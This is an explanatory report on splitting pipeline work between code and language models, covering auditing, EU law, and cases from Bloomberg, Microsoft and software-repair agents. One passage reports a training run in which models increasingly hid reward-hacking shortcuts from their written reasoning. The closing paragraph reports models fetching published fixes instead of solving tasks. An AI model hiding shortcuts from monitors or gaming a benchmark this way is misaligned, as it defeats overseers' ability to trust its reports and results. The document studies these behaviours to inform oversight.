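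A successful replay shows that this code, given the stored results, takes the recorded steps. For example, it would confirm that a diagnosis of "true" led to the patient's approval. If someone has since changed the rule, the code may request a step that doesn't match the history, so an auditor needs the version that ran at the time. The auditor should also compare the steps' arguments, since a pipeline might use the same Activity to save both approvals and denials.

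A replay applies the coverage rule again only if the builder put it in the Workflow code. If the rule is inside an Activity, the replay only reads back the recorded result, as it does with the model's output.

Replay can't show that the model would return "true" again, or that "true" was correct, since a misread chart replays just as a correctly read one does. It also can't detect a stored result that somebody falsified consistently. If a model call had not finished before a crash, recovery can't guarantee the same result as a run that never crashed, although Temporal describes the two results as identical. The model executes that call after the crash, and it might have answered differently earlier.

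Stored outputs are also useful for testing changes. A builder who adds a gate for diabetes diagnoses with a normal A1C could run the new code on the stored fields from last year's cases and list every approval the gate would have stopped, without calling the model. The builder would need a separate test program rather than a replay, because the new code would not match the old histories.

### A model's written reasoning is not a log

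Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is also model output, though it can look like an explanation of the decision. Code's log entry for a tool call exists because the code made that call, but a sentence in the model's reasoning has no such link to whatever produced the answer.

Training can weaken the connection further. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

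Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent, the number not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so its percentages don't apply to the models that builders use. But even at the start, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned.

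Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than all the current models. According to Cheng, nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not yet exist. The ability makes a model's reasoning weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model hides anything. Some reasoning may also never appear as text. A TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) describes "recurrent depth", a technique that reportedly lets OpenAI's Astra model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

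The reasoning is still worth storing because it can suggest what to test. If it mentions the mother's diabetes, the auditor can delete the sentence about it from the chart and see whether the answer changes. That sentence may have caused the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Builders can get more reliable evidence by requiring the model to return, with each field, the exact sentence that supports it. Code can confirm that the sentence appears in the chart, and a reviewer who sees "mother has type 2 diabetes" next to a diabetes diagnosis marked "true" will see that the model recorded the mother's condition as the patient's. The quotation lets a reviewer check whether the answer is right, though it doesn't prove what caused the model to give it.

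### Rules can be unreadable too

The coverage rule is easy to audit partly because it is three lines long. Three yes-or-no conditions have 8 possible combinations, but 20 have more than a million. A company that has added exceptions for years may have thousands of rules, and someone who can read each one may still be unable to predict how they interact. In the eBay fraud system, for example, the final score averages the results of many rule sets, so no single rule explains it.

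One advantage of code is that an auditor can change an input and see exactly how the output changes. The compiled code in the experiment by Trooskens and colleagues took 4.5 milliseconds a run, so changing each of 50 fields in turn would take about a quarter of a second. The same test on a language model needs several calls for each change, because a different answer might be due to chance.

Changing one field at a time can still mislead. Suppose a patient has type 2 diabetes and a BMI of 32, and step therapy has failed. She qualifies on two separate grounds, so changing any single field leaves her approved, which would suggest that none of the fields mattered. A log of which line of code ran would show that the pipeline approved her because of diabetes. For large sets of rules, recording which rules fired as well as the inputs is therefore worthwhile.

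### Explaining a decision under European law

Publishing the rules is not enough in the European Union (EU) either. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the judgment in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

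The Court of Justice ruled that the organisation responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person affected can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

Trade secrets don't automatically override this right. If a company believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the two interests.

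If this law applied to the drug pipeline, a denied patient might learn that the pipeline recorded no diabetes, a BMI of 27 and failed step therapy, and that a BMI of 30 would have got her approved. Code can produce this explanation from the stored fields. Because she knows whether she has diabetes, she can also use the explanation to object if the model misread her chart.

A decision is harder to explain when a model makes all of it. The prompt shows the model's instructions, but not how the facts affected its decision. The company could change the facts, call the model again and report the result. The case concerned a credit assessment, so it doesn't settle whether such tests would sufficiently explain a language model's decision.

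### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also requires record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in recruitment and credit scoring. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

The article lists specific contents only for certain biometric systems: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance notes, wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. According to the notes, organisations using these systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

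For other systems, the Act doesn't specify what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute points out, so a builder could comply without recording every item Mandl and colleagues propose. But a log with only a decision and a version number would probably not serve the article's purposes, because it would be little help in discovering that a model was misreading charts.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The current dates are:

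- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

A system already on the market before the requirements start to apply to it is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing a rule with a model call might count as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

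A pipeline can fall under the Act even without a model. The definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A simple coverage rule probably doesn't do that, but the amended Act's list of AI technologies includes expert and knowledge-based systems, so a large system of rules might still qualify. The GDPR's duty to explain applies to automated decisions whether code or a model makes them.

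## How have organisations divided the work, and why did the division move?

Companies keep changing their pipelines, whereas experiments compare two fixed versions. A few companies have described which steps they moved between code and a model, and why. These accounts cover large-scale, real work, but the people who wrote them also built the systems.

### Two code migrations at Bloomberg

*Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bloomberg, the financial-data company, replaced ageing software tools across thousands of repositories, the separate stores where teams keep their code. The work was worthwhile but never urgent. A central team used to publish instructions and ask the other teams to follow them, so each team ran into the same problems on its own. In 2026 the central team instead put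 its instructions into a pipeline, which sends each change to the team that owns the code as a pull request, a proposal the team can merge or reject.

The pipeline has five stages:

1. Code assigns the repository to a category of similar repositories and collects information about it.
2. Code fills in the prompt template for that category.
3. The model makes the change, or extracts the data needed to make it.
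4. Code checks the result. If a check fails, code calls the model again with the error messages, up to three times.
5. The model writes a description of the change for the reviewers, with any warnings that remain.

One campaign moved C++ projects from an in-house build system, which turns source code into a working program, to a standard one called CMake. The old build files follow a fixed format, so the model only extracts their contents, such as the source files and libraries, into a schema. Code then generates the new file from templates. Any error in the new file comes from either the extraction or a template, and correcting a template fixes every repository that uses it. Another 1,877 projects were so strictly standardised that a program could convert them without a model.

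The other campaign changed how teams package Python programs, so that each program declares and carries the outside libraries it needs. Its repositories fell into 18 categories with many one-off cases, and the model had to write the changes itself. Code first compared the libraries named in a program's source with those the program had loaded in production. The prompt gave the version in use for any library that appeared in both places. It gave no version for a library that appeared only in the source, because that library might be left over from a test. Corchero and colleagues consider the production records essential, but never compared the pipeline with and without them.

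In the three Python categories with their own prompt templates, the pipeline produced a pull request for 212 of 337 tasks. Most of the other tasks stopped because code found something the pipeline could not migrate safely, such as a dependency it could not identify.

| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Model's task | Extract data for templates | Write the change |
| Checks before the pull request | Schema, build, unit tests | Configuration rules, packaging, a start-up check |
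| Main model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Average model run | 48 seconds | 7.2 minutes |
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

The outcomes date from 30 June 2026, when every pull request was at least two months old. Most had received no decision because the work had little urgency. Teams merged 81 percent of the C++ changes they decided on and 33 percent of the Python ones, so slower responses from Python teams don't fully explain the gap.

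### How far an error travels

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the depth of the feedback loop, their term for how far a mistake can get through the process before a check can detect it. This distance is short in the C++ pipeline. The schema check catches malformed extractions, the build catches faulty templates, and the unit tests catch changes in behaviour, all before anyone outside the central team sees the result.

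Errors in the Python pipeline can reach production, a risk that the C++ pipeline has mostly removed. Python programs often import a library under a different name from the package that provides it. For example, `PIL` comes from `pillow`. If the pipeline chooses the wrong package, the program still builds and passes the start-up check, which only tests whether it can print its help text. The mistake appears when the owning team deploys and runs the program, and the migration then has to start again.

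This explanation is plausible, but the campaigns differed in other ways. The C++ projects were similar, so a fix for one carried over to many. Their campaign started earlier, and merges were still arriving steadily when the study ended. Teams may also see a new build file as less risky than new packaging. The C++ campaign had a part-time engineer to support reviewers, and the model's task was different. With only two campaigns, we can't tell how much each of these differences contributed.

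The merge rate also understates the benefit. In 34 of the 51 Python repositories where a team had rejected the pipeline's change, the team later did the migration itself, and 14 of those teams reused most of the pipeline's work. Some teams had closed the pull request only because they could not edit it. Unlike the C++ pipeline, the Python pipeline did not run unit tests. One developer found its change very useful but wrote that part of it had broken some tests, and wished the pipeline had run them first.

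The central team estimates that a C++ migration takes about two person-days by hand and a Python one takes one or two. At those rates, the 729 merged changes would have taken about 1,430 to 1,460 person-days by hand. That figure leaves out the time spent building the pipeline and reviewing its output, so it isn't a net saving.

### Which steps Bloomberg moved

During the project the team upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and it moved steps in both directions.

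The team moved classification from the model to code. In an earlier campaign, a model had assigned repositories to categories, and it could put the same repository in different categories on different runs. The repository would then get a different prompt and different checks, which made failures hard to trace. Calling a model for every repository in the company was also wasteful. The team replaced these calls with a registry compiled from existing company records. Much of the answer was already on file, as with the merged code changes at Imprint.

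The team moved some input preparation from code to the model. Engineers had spent weeks writing code to work out which libraries a program imported, because earlier models did this unreliably. The newer model handled many of these cases directly, so the team cut back the code. After each upgrade, the team kept a preparatory step only if it made the pipeline more reproducible or easier to debug. The engineers shifted their effort to writing fuller reference documents for the model. The Python tool now has about 4,300 lines of ordinary code, 230 lines that call the model, and 3,600 lines of prompts and documentation.

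The team kept validation in code throughout and only ever added checks, reasoning that an undetected error could damage hundreds of repositories. Its working rule was to give the model a larger role in generating changes but none in verifying them.

Corchero and colleagues did not run controlled comparisons of these moves. Models, prompts and checks often changed at the same time, and the team judged its own system. The case for the registry is still fairly strong, because a lookup gives the same answer each time by design. The case for keeping models out of validation is weaker. The coded checks were stable, but they couldn't catch a wrong package name, and the team did not test whether a second model could.

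### Turning agent runs into procedures at Microsoft

Bloomberg's engineers decided for themselves what to move. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that moves work from the model to code according to set criteria. The system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month in the company's cloud network. When an agent solves a problem, the solution is normally lost, and the next agent to meet the same problem has to solve it again. Malik's system keeps the solution and gradually turns it into code.

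| Kind of procedure | What the model does | Tokens per run | Share of runs after eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-run | Investigates freely; a person approves changes | 10,000–50,000 | About 25% |
| Hybrid | Interprets or classifies at set steps | 1,000–5,000 | About 30% |
| Fixed | Nothing | 0 | About 45% |

After an agent resolves a new kind of incident, software reads the trace and lists the tool calls in order. It identifies the conditions that determined which branches the agent took and replaces details such as device names with variables. Later agents follow the resulting template.

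A template can become a hybrid procedure after ten successful runs. At least 90 percent of the runs must have taken the same sequence of actions, none may have broken a safety rule, and no person may have overridden the agent recently. The new procedure must also pass tests generated from the old traces. A rule replaces the model wherever the model always gave the same classification.

The procedure can become fixed after 50 successful hybrid runs if the model's classifications were at least 99 percent consistent, the rules cover every variation in the input so far, and a person reviews the final code. At exactly 50 runs, a single disagreement would put consistency below 99 percent.

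Procedures can also move back from fixed code towards the model. In one case, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a fixed procedure could no longer read it. The system returned the procedure to a hybrid form, in which a model interpreted the new format, then converted it back to fixed code after a series of clean runs. This worked because the failure was obvious. If the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the old code might have kept reading the wrong one, and only a test of those values would have revealed the error.

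### Where the saving came from

At launch, agents handled essentially every incident. Over the next eight months, the share handled by fixed workflows rose from zero to about 45 percent, and the cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent. The number of incidents roughly doubled in that time, so total spending must have fallen by roughly 40 percent or more.

The new mix of procedures is enough to explain the fall. At both ends of Malik's ranges, a hybrid run uses a tenth of the tokens of an agent run. Compared with using agents for everything, the mix after eight months therefore uses

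0.25 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.28

of the tokens, a fall of 72 percent. If the 45 percent that became fixed had stopped at the hybrid stage, the figure would have been

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325

or a fall of 67.5 percent. By this estimate, nearly all of the saving came from no longer letting the model choose the steps. Removing the model altogether added less than five points, though it also cut the running time to milliseconds and made the procedure repeatable.

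This is only a consistency check, because Malik reports no comparison group. Model prices may have fallen during those eight months, and the additional incidents may have been easier than the earlier ones. The saving also depends on problems recurring, so an organisation whose incidents were mostly new would keep paying for agents.

### What ten clean runs can prove

The promotion criteria rest partly on counts of successful runs, and ten is a small number. Suppose a procedure fails with probability f and its runs are independent. It then completes n runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n clean runs, at 95 percent confidence, is

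f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This gives 26 percent for ten clean runs and 5.8 percent for fifty. Bringing the limit below 1 percent takes 299 clean runs.

These are upper limits, and most procedures with ten clean runs will be much better than that. But a system that tries many procedures will promote some poor ones. A procedure that fails one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of completing ten runs without a failure, and one that fails one time in fifty has a 36 percent chance of completing fifty. Malik's criteria also don't specify whether a failure restarts the count, and if it doesn't, ten successes would be even weaker evidence of reliability.

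The other safeguards compensate for some of this. The generated tests and the human review can reject a faulty procedure whose runs happened to succeed, and the system demotes a procedure that later fails visibly. Malik reports that fewer than 5 percent of repairs were false positives, presumably meaning repairs that nobody needed, and that customers noticed none of them. The thresholds are also only defaults. Waiting for 299 clean runs would delay promotion by about a month for an incident that occurs 300 times a month, which seems acceptable where a wrong repair could do damage. The delay would be more than twelve years for an incident that occurs twice a month.

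Successful runs, however many, cannot show how a procedure will handle a change that has not happened yet. The procedure that broke after the firmware update had passed every threshold.

*Building an internal agent* describes how Imprint, a smaller company, follows the same path with less infrastructure. Its engineers still start every new workflow with a model in control and rewrite it as a script only if it proves unreliable or slow. Claude Code can almost always turn the prompt into a working script in one attempt, and the script then goes through ordinary code review. Because the rewrite takes so little work, the engineers have less reason to decide at the start which workflows to script.

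### A team that gave the model more control

Other teams have moved control over the order of steps from code to the model. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that plan and run experiments on industrial recommendation systems. One agent reads research papers and past results and proposes the next experiment. Engineers first coded the order in which it read sources, checked its proposals and repaired them. But new papers and new starting models often needed another branch in the code, so the team let the agent choose what to read and revise. Code still controlled permissions, budgets, output checks and the delivery of finished proposals.

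After the change, the agent could keep reading without settling on a proposal, or reopen the whole investigation in response to a small comment. The team then brought back a little of the fixed order by separating exploration from revision. The agent first submits a complete proposal, then deals only with whatever is blocking its approval.

Code and a second model both check every proposal. In two cases that Yang and colleagues describe, the first draft passed the code checks but the reviewing model found a serious mistake. One draft was supposed to combine two earlier experiments, but the component it added to the first was already there. Code can confirm that a cited piece of code exists, but it would be hard to program a check that detects when a proposed combination adds nothing. Bloomberg's rule against verification by models would have ruled out this kind of review, although it can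 work alongside code checks, as it does here.

Code rotates through the types of experiment, and the agent chooses a specific experiment within each type. The team kept this rotation fixed because it found no consistent gain when it replayed past decisions with more elaborate scheduling, including scheduling by agents.

Of 636 completed experiments, 560 improved on the existing model by a standard measure of ranking accuracy. The team doesn't report how the old coded sequence would have done, so we can't tell from this result whether giving the agent control helped. The engineers made the move because they kept having to write new branches, and that is the clearest evidence for it.

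### How common are fixed workflows?

The widest evidence on practice comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot.

Sixteen of the 20 teams used predefined workflows. One team, which automates insurance approvals for clinicians, always has its system look up the coverage, review the medical necessity and then identify risks, but the agent works on its own within each step. Only one team let an agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests. Teams said they limited autonomy because the problems were complex, the model's plans varied from run to run, and long runs were slow.

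In the survey, 68 percent of deployed systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. An agent could choose each of its steps freely and then wait for approval, so these figures don't show that workflows were fixed, although people often cite them as evidence of that. The direct evidence for fixed workflows is the 16 of 20, a small sample that the researchers drew from their own professional contacts, mostly in the Americas. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

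The models have also improved a great deal since then. A more recent study of n8n templates by Tang and colleagues shows that fixed structure need not be simple. Only 23 percent of the templates were a single straight line of steps, while others branched, merged or looped. But n8n asks its users to draw the steps in advance, so its templates are weak evidence of how often builders elsewhere let a model choose the steps. Most programming tools now let the model choose them.

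### Agentless and the argument from better models

Much hand-written structure exists because a model was bad at something. Models improve within months, and the structure then has to be maintained for no benefit. It may also hold a better model back, for example by forcing it through a search procedure that it no longer needs. On this view, a team that builds an elaborate pipeline today is mostly adding code that someone will later have to remove. Bloomberg's code for analysing imports is a good example, since it took weeks to write and a model upgrade made much of it unnecessary.

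Software repair has the longest record on this question. In 2024, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether repairing software needed agents at all. Their fixed pipeline has three phases:

- To locate the fault, a model reads the list of files and picks suspicious ones, then narrows the search to functions and finally to the places to edit.
- To repair it, the model writes several candidate changes.
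- To choose among them, code runs the existing tests and a new test, written by the model, that reproduces the fault.

In Agentless, the model never decides what to do next. The pipeline solved 96 of the 300 tasks in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, or 32 percent, at $0.70 per task, the best result among open-source systems at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* also named Agentless as the best open-source scaffold for GPT-4o, which used it to solve 33.2 percent of the tasks in a cleaned-up version of the benchmark.

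Xia and colleagues gave three reasons for not letting the model choose its steps. First, models misused complicated tools. Second, they became confused when they had many possible actions, and after 30 or 40 turns it was hard to find the turn where a run had gone wrong. Third, they were poor at recognising misleading information, so a single bad step could affect everything after it. These were mostly weaknesses of the models of 2024, except for the difficulty of tracing a long run, which has little to do with how capable the model is.

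Agents overtook the fixed pipeline within a year. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the best score on the cleaned-up benchmark was 75.2 percent, while a newer version of Agentless had reached 50.8 percent. The entries used different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of fixed steps. *PatchPilot* (2025), which combined the two approaches, reached 64.6 percent. It kept the three-step search for the fault but gave the model tools to look through the code. Its developers considered the three-step search more stable and efficient than asking a model to find the line directly.

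The fixed design is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how a family of models was trained, used a simplified version of Agentless for software tasks. Because the steps were fixed, training could focus on writing the repair.

### What leading software agents do now

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Nine run the same basic loop, in which the model chooses tool calls until it decides to stop. One exception is Aider, in which code applies the model's edits, runs checks and tests, and calls the model again with any errors, up to three times by default.

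Code still limits most of these loops. Gemini CLI ends a session after 100 turns by default and stops a run after five identical tool calls. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three identical calls. The Hermes agent can block the model from finishing if the model has changed code without producing new evidence that the code works. Pi deliberately has no turn limit and stops only when the model does. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examined 13 open-source coding agents, found that their designs are better described as mixtures of several kinds of loop than as separate types.

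The code around the model can be short. The mini-SWE-agent system has about 100 lines and gives the model one tool, the command line. Barbaste and colleagues note that its reported scores are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, although the scores come from different models and dates.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared three scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, using seven models. They also repeated runs with nothing changed to measure how much scores vary by chance. On a set of 45 hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13 percent. On a larger set of 445 tasks, with four of the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

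Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. One Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode, which did not continue the model's answers when they hit a length limit. A DeepSeek model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. So a scaffold can affect scores, but a builder can't tell from how it works with one model how it will work with another.

These results seem to conflict with Epoch AI's older view that the scaffold determines scores on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark as much as the model's own ability does. Yet Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes testing models in a simple loop, one action at a time. The older view may have been true of weaker models or poorly matched scaffolds, but for the models that Liu and Han tested, elaborate structure around the loop usually added little to the pass rate.

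That only partly supports the argument from better models. In all three scaffolds the model chooses the steps, so the study doesn't compare a model in control with a fixed pipeline such as Agentless. The COBOL experiment did compare the two on a well-defined job, and mean accuracy was almost the same. Software repair also suits agents unusually well, because each project comes with tests that code can run. Many of the teams in Pan and colleagues had no such check. An insurance agent's mistake, for example, may be noticed only when a patient's approval is delayed.

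### Cost, repeatability and accountability

The usual reply is that even a model that always chose the right steps might cost more than a script, vary its steps from run to run, or leave nobody accountable for the result.

Scaffolds of similar capability can differ widely in cost, though the difference depends on the model. In the experiments by Liu and Han, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites a larger gap for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of command-line tasks, where one scaffold used about 65 times as many input tokens as another and scored 5.7 points lower.

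But most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed considered the cost of running a model negligible next to the wages of the experts it helped, and Bloomberg's team found it negligible next to the engineers' time. Cost became a strong reason for fixed procedures at Microsoft because the same incidents recurred by the thousand.

Repeatability depends partly on capability. A better model would probably have sorted Bloomberg's repositories more consistently, and might have made the registry less necessary. But upgrading the model can also change how a delegated step behaves, while a scripted step stays the same. Some of the teams in Pan and colleagues kept old models running alongside new ones because the new ones broke prompts and tests built around the old models' behaviour.

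Of the reasons for the division, accountability depends least on the model's capability. Malik grants autonomy to a specific procedure for a specific kind of action, based on its record, and does not grant it automatically to a more capable model. Bloomberg's Python teams, who would have to deal with any failure in production, took a similar view. They rejected most of the changes they ruled on because they lacked evidence that each one worked, even though the stronger of the two models had written many of them.

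However, the reply doesn't justify keeping code that only makes up for a weak model, such as Bloomberg's import analysis or the engineer-written reading order that Yang and colleagues abandoned. It applies best to spending limits, permissions and checks, which both teams left in code, and to work that recurs often enough to be worth writing down.

More capable models can also require new restrictions. Liu and Han found that, in early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71 percent of attempts instead of working it out. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked all network traffic except the connection to the model.
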